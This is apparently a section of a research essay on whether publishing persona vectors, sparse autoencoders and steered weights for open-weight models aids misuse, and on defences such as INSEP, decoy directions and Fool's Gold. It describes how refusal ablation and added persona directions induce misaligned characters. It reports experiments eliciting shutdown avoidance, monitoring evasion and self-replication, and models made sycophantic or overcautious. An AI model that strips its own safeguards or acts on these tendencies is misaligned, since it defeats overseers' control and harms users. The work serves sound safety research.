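Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted applications, including services for malicious code, hacking and erotic role-play. In the others, experienced users explained how to build local substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. The search would have missed any discussion of persona vectors that didn't mention one of the named models.

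The absence of reports is still weak evidence that misusers have found little use for the technique. For comparison, Arditi and colleagues published their account of the refusal direction in 2024, and by July 2025 Lin and colleagues could identify 548 models that developers had made by refusal ablation. Persona vectors date from 2025 and the statement by Moskvoretskii and colleagues from May 2026, so misusers had had a similar amount of time. But refusal ablation is easier to observe, because it produces a finished model that many people want for legitimate or at least private reasons and willingly share in public. Misuse of persona vectors could be equally common among criminals and far less visible.

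The record up to 2026 may also be a poor guide to what happens if steering becomes more convenient. Production of uncensored models almost quadrupled after one tool made it simple, even though the underlying technique was more than a year old. A similar tool for misaligned characters could let people who lack the skill today use persona steering. They would still have to prefer it to prompting an uncensored model with a description of the character they want.

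## What publishing a persona vector gives away

Besides the vector, a project on persona vectors usually produces a finding, a method, a set of contrasting examples and some steered text, and perhaps a trained SAE or an altered copy of the model. The researchers can publish some of these and withhold others. The fourth premise of the worry, that publication makes it easier to induce a misaligned character, may hold for only some of them.

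How much an item gives away also depends on what its readers already have. The people of concern have an open-weight model and can read the existing literature, so publication matters only if it lets them do something new.

### What researchers can release

| Item | What a reader can newly do with it | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| The finding that a direction exists | Judge that a search is worth the effort | Suggestive for any similar model |
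| The extraction method | Compute a direction for any trait they can illustrate | Any model whose activations they can read |
| Contrasting examples | Avoid having to write or generate text that shows the trait | Any model |
| The vector | Avoid having to extract it | The model it came from, and perhaps close relatives |
| A trained SAE | Search many thousands of ready-made directions | The model it came from, and perhaps close relatives |
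| Steered outputs | Follow any harmful advice in them, or train another model on them | Any model, or none |
| Altered weights | Run the changed model without steering software | That model only |

By 2026, the basic finding and method were already largely public. Most papers on steering include some form of the difference-of-averages recipe, so it would remain available even if a new paper were withheld.

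A new finding can still help a misuser if it removes an obstacle, such as the damage that strong steering does to a model. Zhu and Zhu (2026) report in *One Token Can Be Enough* that steering only the very start of a response often keeps much of the effect of steering all of it, while reducing the model's general ability less. They tested this on refusals, sentiment, politeness and answer formatting, in four models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. They did not steer towards misaligned characters, and they measured ability with tests of knowledge and mathematics, on which a model can score normally even when its prose is incoherent. If the result extends to misaligned characters, it would probably help a misuser more than another "evil" vector would.

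Contrasting examples work on any model, because each model turns the same text into its own activations. Large collections are already public, although *Painless Activation Steering* describes making examples by hand as laborious. Wicaksana and colleagues took examples of power-seeking, wealth-seeking and two other risky traits from a set that Anthropic released in 2022. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, drew 10,000 toxic comments and 10,000 harmless ones from a public dataset. Examples of malicious answers can also serve as fine-tuning data. Someone could submit them to a company's fine-tuning service for a closed model, where a vector would be useless, although the company might notice and refuse.

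The same is true of steered outputs, which are also the only item on the list that can do harm without a model. If a steered model explains how to commit a crime, anyone who reads its answer learns how. Most published samples from misaligned personas contain no such instructions, so the main reason to withhold them is that they are unpleasant to read.

Altered weights require the least skill from the person who receives them. *Painless Activation Steering* points out that adding a fixed vector is mathematically equivalent to changing one set of constants inside the model. Anyone with a working vector can therefore build it into an ordinary model file, which others can run without knowing anything about activations. Uncensored models spread as finished downloads, and a model with a villainous persona could too if enough people wanted one.

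### Why withholding a vector protects little

If a researcher computes an "evil" vector for an open-weight model but doesn't publish it, anyone with the weights can still compute another. *Painless Activation Steering* describes a fully automated version of the method that doesn't require anyone to write prompts or label features. The program runs the model on questions with known answers, sorts the results and averages the activations. This took about 103 seconds for 4,000 questions on data-centre hardware. Increasing the number of examples from 12 to 2,400 improved the results only moderately.

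That speed applies to fairly simple targets. The vectors changed how three models answered mostly multiple-choice questions about bias, morality, truthfulness and flattery. They also helped, but less, when the model answered bias questions in its own words. A coherent malicious character is a harder target, and finding a vector that produces one would take more trial and error. Still, if extraction takes minutes, keeping one vector secret delays a capable person very little.

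A vector is also useless to someone who can only exchange text with a model. *Painless Activation Steering* presents this as an advantage for companies. Users can sometimes trick a model into revealing its hidden instructions, but a steering vector never appears in the text, and outsiders cannot meaningfully exploit it while the model's activations stay hidden. The paper leaves a full security analysis to others.

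The vector's small size makes withholding it even less practical. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it takes up less than 10 kilobytes, compared with about 50 megabytes for a typical small fine-tuning add-on. Once someone shares the file, nobody can realistically stop others from passing it on.

### Carrying a vector to another model

The most basic obstacle to using a vector on a different model is that the two models' activations may have different numbers of entries. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries and one in Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584, so a vector from the first cannot be added to an activation in the second. Even when two unrelated models have activations of the same size, the entries represent different things. Someone could try to learn a translation from one model's activations to the other's, but this would require running both models and reading their activations,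 and anyone able to do that could more easily compute a new vector for the second model.

Persona vectors can transfer between closely related models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from early in a model's pre-training still steered the finished chat model. Soligo and colleagues found one vector that made several misaligned copies of the same model behave better. A vector for a popular open-weight model may therefore work, though somewhat less well, on the many fine-tuned versions other people have made from it. Publishing one vector could then affect more than one model, though the weights of all these models would already be public.

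Between unrelated models, even knowledge about which steered personas are dangerous carries over poorly, as Li, Yang and colleagues found.

### What a ready-made vector saves

A published vector does save some work, though, and how much depends on how the researchers found it. A vector computed as a difference of averages might save an afternoon. One found by searching SAE features could save days or weeks, since Vetter and colleagues needed hours to test a single feature at a single strength.

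Readers also learn that the vector works. Most of the plausible features that Vetter and colleagues tried did not induce misalignment, so a direction known to induce it is much more useful than an untested one with a label that sounds sinister.

But to make steering work, a person also has to know where in the model to add the vector and how strongly. *TopoSteer* used two automatic methods to choose the layers when steering a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model towards conscientiousness. The model gave the conscientious answer a probability of 52% with one method and 85% with the other. The choice of method mattered much less in larger Qwen models.

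Wicaksana and colleagues provide a more relevant example, because one of their traits was evil. They steered a Llama model towards evil, hallucination and sycophancy at once, and measured how quickly each trait's score rose as they increased the steering strength. They compared three methods, using the same evil vector in each. Merging the three trait vectors into one gave a slope of 0.011 for evil. Giving each vector its own fixed layer gave −0.018, so the model became very slightly less evil as the steering strength increased. Their own method, SYNC, which moves each vector from layer to layer as the model writes, gave 0.097.

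The order reversed for sycophancy in a Mistral model, where the fixed layers gave a slope of 0.299 and SYNC gave −0.014. Wicaksana and colleagues advise reading these numbers as a ranking of methods, not as exact sizes. Someone who wanted only one trait would also not face the problem of combining several. But someone who receives only the vector does not get the settings or software that its effect depends on.

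Researchers are automating that part as well. SYNC chooses layers while the model runs, without a search beforehand, and *TopoSteer* chooses them from the activations already collected to make the vector. *TopoSteer* took about eight minutes per model, on average, to run all six of its test personas. As such methods improve, both using and making a vector will take less skill, so a published vector will save even less work.

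A published vector most helps people who could apply one but could not compute one. This group is probably small, because both tasks require software that can access a model's activations while it runs, and reading activations is no harder than overwriting them. Publishing a tested vector together with its settings and a program that applies them could enlarge the group considerably, since a beginner would then need only a suitable computer. The single-command tool for removing refusals seems to have similarly increased the number of people who make uncensored models.

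### A released SAE and what came of it

One release shows how researchers on both sides of the question might use such material. In 2025 Andy Arditi, who had worked on the refusal direction, and Runjin Chen, who had worked on persona vectors, trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to find the features behind emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, looked for features that had shifted, and described ten in each model that seemed related to misalignment. One Llama feature produced a character eager for destruction, and another produced talk of controlling people through guilt and isolation. Removing each model's ten features made the fine-tuned copies noticeably less misaligned.

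They stopped the project when they learned of OpenAI's similar work, but released the SAEs. Each had about 131,000 features and took 500 million activations to train. Vetter and colleagues later used these SAEs for the Llama and Qwen parts of their study.

The release therefore saved other researchers a substantial training job and led to a better understanding of which features suppress misalignment. It would also have saved a misuser that job and the effort of persuading a model to play a villain. But even the strongest single feature in these two models made only a minority of answers misaligned, and there is no sign that anyone used the SAEs to cause harm.

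Arditi and Chen could have deleted the worrying features before releasing the SAEs. But this would have removed the part most useful for safety, because developers need the features that respond to a misaligned character in order to detect it. Deletion also might not have prevented misuse, because several features can produce similar behaviour, and the deleted ones might not have been the most dangerous.

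A public website later hosted both SAEs, with a page for each feature and a way to steer the models from a browser. This qualifies the argument that directions are useless without white-box access, since the website provides that access to visitors, who need no special hardware or programming skill. But the website's operator can limit steering strength, remove features and watch for abuse, none of which is possible with a downloaded model.

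### How researchers justify their releases

Most researchers who publish on steering acknowledge the risk and release their work anyway. Wicaksana and colleagues explain this choice in more detail than most, giving three reasons why the added risk from SYNC is limited.

The need for white-box access is the soundest of the three. It protects anyone who offers a model only as an online service. It doesn't protect open-weight models, which are the ones of concern here, but Wicaksana and colleagues don't claim that it does.

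They also say that SYNC adds nothing to the danger of the vectors themselves, because earlier work had published them. This doesn't quite fit their description of their methods, in which they extract vectors for both of their models, some by averaging and some by a training run for each persona. They clearly took the traits, much of the example data and the recipes from earlier work, but at least some of the vectors they released are probably new. A weaker version of the argument still holds, since anyone could have followed the same published recipes and got similar results.

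Their remaining reason is that the method can suppress a persona as easily as it elicits one, and they think suppression is the use that matters in practice. This is a good reason to think the method is beneficial, but it doesn't limit the risk, because whoever runs the model chooses the vector's sign, and someone misusing it will choose the harmful one.

Wicaksana and colleagues released the prompts, the vectors and the code, but withheld the text the steered models wrote. They describe that text as the only new objectionable material their work created, and they printed a few shortened samples because readers could not otherwise check their description. In one sample, a user asks about dealing with an opponent. The unsteered model recommends listening and negotiation, while the steered model invents a criminal gang and praises its methods of deception.

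This policy makes sense as a way to spare readers, but it withholds the wrong material if the aim is to prevent misuse. Anyone with the prompts, vectors and code can generate similar text, whereas someone with only the text could not recover the vectors. Withholding the text hinders only people who would use it to fine-tune a different model, and they could easily produce their own.

Dixon and colleagues make a similar distinction. They publish all their code but say that the toxic text their models generated is not for distribution, and they call steering "inherently dual-use". Their best method cut toxic answers from 34% to 2% in a small Gemma model and from 27% to 5% in a small Llama model. They also use the same general approach to make models write about balloons, churches and other harmless subjects, so someone could presumably steer towards toxicity by swapping the two sets of comments.

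Other statements are more general. Zhu and Zhu warn that steering can strengthen harmful behaviour and that their experiments don't establish that a steered model is safe to deploy, but they too publish their code. *Painless Activation Steering* urges readers to apply the method responsibly. *TopoSteer* calls for documentation with any release and safety tests before deployment. Documentation would mainly help honest users, who might otherwise apply a vector without knowing its side effects. Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that people can tamper with shared vectors, which gives these users another reason to be careful.

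None of these papers mentions withholding a direction because of what adding it to a model's activations could do, and there seems to be no well-known case of a researcher or company doing so. The closest case is OpenAI's work on GPT-4o. Outsiders can read about the model's toxic persona feature, but they could not use it even if they had the vector, because OpenAI has kept the weights private.

### Estimating rare failures with an unsafe copy

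Researchers also have good reasons to induce bad behaviour. A model that behaves well in nearly every test may still misbehave once in ten thousand answers. If a model receives a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it would produce one such answer a day on average.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily ordinary testing misses these cases. The study tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next token, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

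Generating 10,000 answers to every request is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues instead steer a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the steering. This is a standard statistical technique called importance sampling. With k answers x₁, …, x_k from the steered copy, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × harm(xᵢ)

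Here p is the probability that the original model writes the answer, q is the probability that the steered copy writes it, and harm is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the steered copy gives it once in 10. About 10 of 100 answers from the copy will be that harmful answer. Weighting each by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, makes their total 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. Sampling the original model 500 times would give only about a 5% chance of seeing the harmful answer even once.

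If the steering is too strong, the steered copy writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, and these add almost nothing to the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore search automatically for a copy that misbehaves often enough but still resembles the original. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

They steered with the refusal direction for the harmful requests and with persona vectors for sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each of these two traits. In two models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for sycophancy, the rarer trait. They did not try an evil vector. It should also be useful, since a well-trained model probably shows malice even more rarely than sycophancy, though an extremely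 rare trait might be harder to induce in a copy that still resembles the original.

The technique could itself be misused. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and they note that someone trying to jailbreak a model could use their estimates to search for a wording that works. In their impact statement, they mention only the benefits to safety testing.

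### Adding a bad trait during training

Developers can also use a bad trait's direction to stop a model from learning that trait from flawed training data. They add the direction during training and remove it afterwards.

A simplified example shows why this might work. Suppose the model's activations start at 0 along an "evil" direction v, and the flawed examples are easiest to imitate when the activations reach 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce the 3, so the finished model is more evil. If the developer adds 3v throughout training, the activations are already at 3, and training doesn't push the weights to move them further along v. When the developer removes the 3v, the activations return to 0.

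By the same reasoning, subtracting the direction during training should backfire. With 3v subtracted, the weights would have to supply 6v to reach the same point, and the finished model, without the subtraction, would be left at 6v. Projecting the direction out instead removes everything the weights supply along v, so supplying more doesn't help during training.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports two results consistent with this idea. Steering away from a persona direction during training roughly doubled misalignment, while removing the direction throughout training reduced it by about two thirds. These results support the idea only indirectly, because the two experiments used different kinds of fine-tuning and neither result comes from adding the direction. Training might also produce the same bad behaviour in another way, as seems to have happened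 when BLOCK-EM penalised particular features.

Both protective uses need a direction that works when someone adds it, and a cautious publisher might want to withhold that kind of direction. Withholding it would hardly affect large developers, who could compute their own. The people most likely to benefit from a published vector are small companies and academics who fine-tune open-weight models and have little time for interpretability research.

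### Whether publication favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway and whether good defences are possible. In computer security, disclosing a flaw in a program often favours defenders, because the program's maker can then repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same holds for AI research, where a repair may not exist.

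Withholding a persona vector does little to stop a determined attacker, who can quickly compute one using the public method and examples. This favours publication, but the benefit of publishing a vector is also limited because defenders can compute one just as easily. Most of the benefit and most of the risk come from publishing better methods.

The case for publishing is weaker when it comes to defences. A company that learns of a dangerous direction can monitor it in its own service or change the next version of its model, but it cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded. A software maker can at least offer an update that most users want to install, whereas someone who deliberately runs a malicious character does not want it repaired.

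The fourth premise therefore holds only weakly for a bare vector, because publishing one saves a capable person a modest amount of work. It holds more strongly for a tested vector that comes with settings and easy software, and most strongly for altered weights, which anyone can run. Researchers could publish their measurements and methods, share working packages only with people who have a use for them, and still keep most of the scientific benefit. Limiting access this way would matter most for a newly released model, before other people have had time to build their own packages.

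## Whether released weights can be made to resist

A developer might try to release the weights of a model in which nobody can induce a misaligned character. An obvious approach is to make the model hard to change, but that would also hinder developers and honest users who need to change it.

### Easy to correct and easy to redirect

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) uses "steerability" to mean how well any intervention, including prompts, fine-tuning and added directions, changes a model's behaviour. Steerability is authorised when developers or users get the behaviour they intend, and unauthorised when attackers get behaviour the developer has forbidden. Safety requires high authorised steerability, so that a developer can make the model stop or refuse, while security requires low unauthorised steerability. The two kinds of steerability are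 hard to separate in an open-weight model because everyone has the same access to it.

Hoscilowicz tested six versions of Qwen3 on 76 scenarios designed to elicit behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring and self-replicating. Each prompt ended with a short passage that either encouraged or forbade this behaviour, and another model judged the answers. The table compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions.

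| Model | Bad behaviour when encouraged | Bad behaviour when forbidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 66% | 24% | 42 points |
| 4B instruction-trained | 72% | 4% | 68 points |
| 30B base | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| 30B instruction-trained | 82% | 3% | 79 points |

The instruction-trained models behaved better when told to behave well and worse when told to behave badly. This is the conflict in its simplest form. The result is unsurprising, because this training teaches models to follow instructions. The experiment also used only prompts, so it doesn't show that a model resistant to persona directions must be hard for its developer to correct.

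The conflict may be less severe for persona directions, for two reasons. First, Vetter and colleagues found that the features that best induce misalignment are often not the ones that best suppress it, so it is conceivable that a model could respond to subtracting a direction but not to adding one. Second, a developer can make most corrections before releasing the weights, in which case a rigid model would mainly hinder the companies and researchers who adapt it afterwards.

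### Filtering villains out of the training data

A developer could try to keep a model from learning about misaligned characters by filtering harmful text out of its pre-training data. Someone who holds the weights can switch off activation capping or a filter on the model's answers, but they can't bring out a character the model never learned.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on filtering training data. Removing text about whole scientific or engineering domains seems to give lasting protection, and several studies have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology this way. Filtering for simpler propensities, such as toxicity, or for niche scientific topics does not seem to give lasting protection. The details of the filter also matter. One study found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss,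 OpenAI's open-weight model. Another used a filter that took less than 1% of the model's training compute but also removed many harmless documents.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a technical capability depends on many facts, which someone would have to supply again. A propensity depends more on how the model uses what it already knows, so a little further training could restore it.

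A misaligned character looks much more like a propensity. It consists mostly of motives and manner, and GPT-4o acquired one from coding examples that didn't involve any such character. Descriptions of misaligned characters are also common in novels, histories and news reports. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors very early in pre-training, so a filter on the training data would probably have to be very thorough from the start.

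Even a perfect filter would cause problems, because a model has to understand malicious people to recognise a fraud, summarise a crime novel or warn someone about a manipulative partner. It may be hard to keep this understanding while removing the ability to act like such people, since in GPT-4o, at least, the toxic persona feature seems to be involved in both.

Filtering could still limit how much damage an induced character does. A model that never learned the relevant biology would give poor advice about pathogens when playing a villain, however strongly someone steered it. Filtering wouldn't help against manipulation, which needs no specialist knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

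Unlearning tries to remove a capability or concept from a trained model. Hoscilowicz describes the hope that a model without the internal features for a hazard could not produce it, whatever anyone did. Casper and colleagues caution that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Successfully unlearning misaligned characters would also have the same drawback as a perfect filter, because the model would lose its understanding of them along with the behaviour.

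### Making refusal harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training leaves the model's knowledge in place and is meant to make the finished weights hard to alter usefully. In one version that Hoscilowicz describes, small amounts of fine-tuning either fail to produce the behaviour an attacker wants or damage the model's other abilities. Hoscilowicz regards this as a deterrent at best. The training also doesn't necessarily affect steering, which leaves the weights unchanged.

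Several recent defences protect against refusal ablation instead. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to deprive the attacker of a usable refusal direction. INSEP fine-tunes the model so that its activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along r, the direction the attacker would compute. With p = h · r for each request, it reduces

d = (mean p for harmful − mean p for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

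Suppose the means are 3 and 0 and each variance is 0.5. Then d is 9, and the groups are easy to tell apart. If training moves the means to 1.6 and 1.4, d falls to 0.04, and the difference of averages carries little information about refusal. The training also rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the model has to represent refusal in some other way.

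Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on a combination of safety, answer quality and general knowledge, because a model that writes gibberish or refuses everything would look safe on a measure of harm alone. After attacks on their refusals, models with INSEP averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for no defence. In Qwen2.5 7B, the harm score after ordinary refusal ablation was 0.05 with INSEP and 0.80 without it. The researchers did not test every kind of adaptive attacker, and they say that INSEP makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

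In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) instead mislead the attacker by editing a few of the model's neurons so that harmful requests also produce a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. If refusal contributes 3 to the difference of averages and this decoy contributes 20, the direction the attacker computes has a cosine similarity with refusal of 3/√(3² + 20²), or about 0.15. Removing this direction removes mostly the decoy, so the model keeps refusing.

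In Llama 3 8B, the defence by Muhamed and colleagues reduced the success rate of standard refusal ablation from 85% to 1.8%, and the rate stayed below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. Applying the defence once took about two minutes on a single processor, while the defences that retrain the model took between one and fifteen hours. It was less effective against attackers who adapted to it. Their success rate reached 65% in the worst case, compared with 58% for the best of the retrained models. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no undefended copy of the model and does no fine-tuning. Their paper appeared after Brugere and colleagues had run their comparison, so no test has compared the two defences.

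### Letting refusal go and corrupting the answers

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the answers they get untrustworthy. The released model behaves almost normally. Once someone removes its refusals, it answers dangerous requests fluently, but its answers often contain an error in a critical step.

The method simulates refusal ablation during training. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to write a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. When training included simulated ablation, the model wrote the marker in 0.55% of answers before real ablation and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, it wrote the marker in 78% of answers before ablation and 0.14% afterwards. A developer can therefore tie a behaviour quite precisely to a particular change in the model.

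Russinovich trained eight models with the defence on chemical and biological hazards, and set criteria in advance for effectiveness and for preserving normal behaviour. Seven models met them. After an attack, 51% to 90% of these models' answers to new dangerous requests contained an error that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence.

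An attacker can still extract correct information with more work. In the most extensive repeated-sampling test, Russinovich recovered a fully usable procedure for 8% of prompts from the defended Qwen3-14B, but for 62.5% from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. False answers also carry a risk, because someone who downloads an altered copy without knowing about the defence could act on a confidently stated falsehood. A check of the answers found that 6.9% of those from defended models might increase the danger, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended ones.

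### Why protecting refusal need not keep a character out

None of the attacks in the main tests of these three defences adds a persona direction. Brugere and colleagues used four attacks that remove refusal from the weights and one that supplies the opening words of the model's answer. Muhamed and colleagues used several forms of refusal ablation and some jailbreak prompts. Russinovich used refusal ablation, further training and jailbreak prompts.

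Brugere and colleagues also list the attacks that researchers originally used to test earlier defences. The closest match to persona steering is in the tests of Representation Rerouting, a defence that was tested against attacks based on representation engineering, a family of methods that includes steering. But its developers scored those attacks on harmful requests, so the results would not show whether a model had become malicious when answering harmless ones.

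*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) notes that whether adding a direction induces a behaviour is a separate property from whether projecting it out suppresses that behaviour. INSEP and the decoy method are meant to preserve refusal when someone projects out the refusal direction, whereas inducing a misaligned character means adding a different direction.

Suppose an activation has three entries. The model refuses when either the first or the third is high, and it turns malicious when the second is high. A harmful request produces (3, 0, 3). If an attacker sets the first entry to zero, the activation becomes (0, 0, 3) and the model still refuses, because the third entry is a backup. A harmless question produces (0, 0, 0). If the attacker adds 3 to the second entry, the activation becomes (0, 3, 0) and the model answers maliciously. The backup doesn't prevent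 this, because a harmless question doesn't trigger a refusal.

Backups help preserve behaviour the developer wants to keep, but they make unwanted behaviour harder to prevent, because each additional way of producing a misaligned character gives a misuser another direction to add. The experiments on open-weight models found several such directions in each model, so a developer would have to block all of them.

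The defences might still help against an induced character that complies with harmful requests. Li and colleagues found that steering vectors weaken a model's safeguards partly by pointing against the refusal direction. If a defended model represents refusal differently, such a vector might increase harmful compliance less than it would in an undefended model. This is untested, and it would not affect a character that volunteers harm.

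The same ideas might also work for persona directions. Someone adding a direction has to find it first, often with the same difference of averages that refusal ablation uses. A developer could try to make malicious and ordinary answers overlap along that direction, as INSEP does for requests, or to plant a decoy there. But this would also make the direction harder for the developer to monitor or subtract, and for other researchers to study. The steerability conflict therefore extends beyond following instructions here, because the protective and harmful uses depend on finding the same direction.

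Fool's Gold is less useful here in its present form. It did not activate when Russinovich bypassed Qwen3-14B's refusals with a jailbreak prompt, and 19% of the answers contained fatal errors, compared with 20% for the original model. The training did not simulate adding a persona direction either, so there is little reason to expect the false answers to appear. The defence also had no effect on requests for persuasive text, which contains no procedure to corrupt. A manipulative character would do most of its harm through such text.

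### Models that resist an added direction

A few experiments have tested whether models can resist an added direction, though none used a misaligned character. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while adding a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability while the steering was still active.

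The 70-billion-parameter model recovered in this way in 3.8% of its answers, and the four smaller models in fewer than 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted an answer in 7,892 attempts. Instructing the largest model to get back on track after going off topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

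Much of this recovery seems to depend on the text the model has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that had begun off topic, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did. It is therefore doubtful that the same tendency would stop a misaligned character, because malicious advice about money is still on topic, unlike an answer about body positions to a question about probability. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that a model can't distinguish harmful from beneficial steering, so stronger resistance could interfere with both.

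Developers could also train a model to notice when someone has altered its activations. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) did this with seven open-weight models. The best model detected 95.5% of added concepts that had not appeared in its training and named 71% of them correctly. No model gave a false alarm on unaltered activations.

In all five models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested on factual questions, training the model to detect steering made it easier to steer towards a wrong answer, raising the success rate by between 4 and 25 percentage points. Under strong steering, the original models tended to become incoherent, while the trained ones remained fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also weakened safeguards. One model complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1% before the training. Incoherence currently limits how strongly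 a misuser can steer a model with persona directions. If detection training kept models fluent under that kind of steering too, they might be easier to turn into convincing villains.

Training a model directly against altered activations seems more promising. Latent adversarial training, one of the defences in both comparisons, trains a model to behave well while its activations are disturbed. A developer could add persona directions during training and reward the model for still answering as its usual assistant. However, the existing version can make models overcautious. In the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, a Llama 3 8B model trained this way answered only 21% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 95% for the original, though the drop was smaller in some other models. A model that ignored persona directions would also be less useful to researchers who add them to estimate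 rare failures.

### Resistance to steering and resistance to change

To test whether any of these methods works, researchers would have to compute several misaligned persona directions afresh from the defended model, add them to it, and test it on both harmless questions and harmful requests. They would also need to check that its answers stayed coherent.

A model that passed could still acquire a misaligned character through fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make undoing them sufficiently burdensome. The defences against refusal ablation do little to achieve even that. After a brief harmful fine-tuning, a small Llama model had a harm score of 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it. None of the other six defences did noticeably better.

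Encryption could in principle prevent both steering and fine-tuning. Hoscilowicz describes a scheme in which people run a model on their own computers with its weights encrypted, so they can use it but can't practically modify it. Such computation is still orders of magnitude too slow for large language models. According to Hoscilowicz, withholding the weights is for now the only widely used way to keep a model easy for its developer to correct and harder for others to redirect.

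## What this means for decisions to release weights

The fifth premise of the worry, that nobody can undo a release of weights, is correct. People can keep adding persona directions to a released model for as long as copies exist. Whether a developer should release a model also depends on what an altered copy could do and what people would lose without the model.

### Why a developer cannot take weights back

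In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released a few months later. When they wrote, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not have recalled those copies if it had found a similar fault. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a developer also cannot ensure that every existing copy receives a safety update.

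Nobody can centrally monitor every copy of a model once its weights are released. A company that runs a closed model can check who its customers are, look for misuse and close accounts. For open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests watching for abuse of similar closed models and examining altered copies that people share publicly. Neither would reveal much about persona steering, which usually leaves no altered copy.

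A release also exposes a model to techniques that nobody has invented yet. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, about a year before researchers introduced persona vectors, so no test at the time could have included the method that Vetter and colleagues later used to induce a misaligned character in the model. The permanence of a release also benefits honest users, who can keep a model they rely on even if its developer loses interest or goes out of business.

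### Release zones that count altered copies

Anyone can alter an open-weight model, so tests of the original show only the minimum harm it could do. In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, published a framework that accounts for this. They ask developers to consider the whole range of altered copies that people might make and to sort each model into one of three zones.

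| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Releases the weights in full, with documentation |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and the sites that host the model | Releases the model in stages or limits who can use it |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks | Suspends or postpones the release |

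A model that behaves perfectly as released therefore doesn't belong in the green zone if someone could easily make it dangerous. Concordia AI and Z.AI include steering among the alterations that developers should test. They don't mention persona-steered copies by name, but such copies presumably count.

A developer chooses a zone by weighing where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend an overall judgement rather than a formula for combining these factors, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. They are clearer that the limit on dangerous capabilities should be lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer of an open-weight model can't add safeguards later.

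They also warn that a series of releases can add up to a large risk even if each one looks acceptable. Suppose a rule lets developers release any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best existing open-weight model on a test of dangerous abilities. Ten releases could raise the best score by 30 points without breaking the rule. Marginal risk is a good measure of what one release adds, but someone also has to track the total.

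### Whether a hostile character counts as a loss of control

Concordia AI and Z.AI cover misuse and accidents, but they leave out the risk that AI systems escape human control. They say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and that they will add it if such evidence appears. However, the red lines they borrow from a companion framework do include loss of control, so a model that crossed that line would still be in the red zone.

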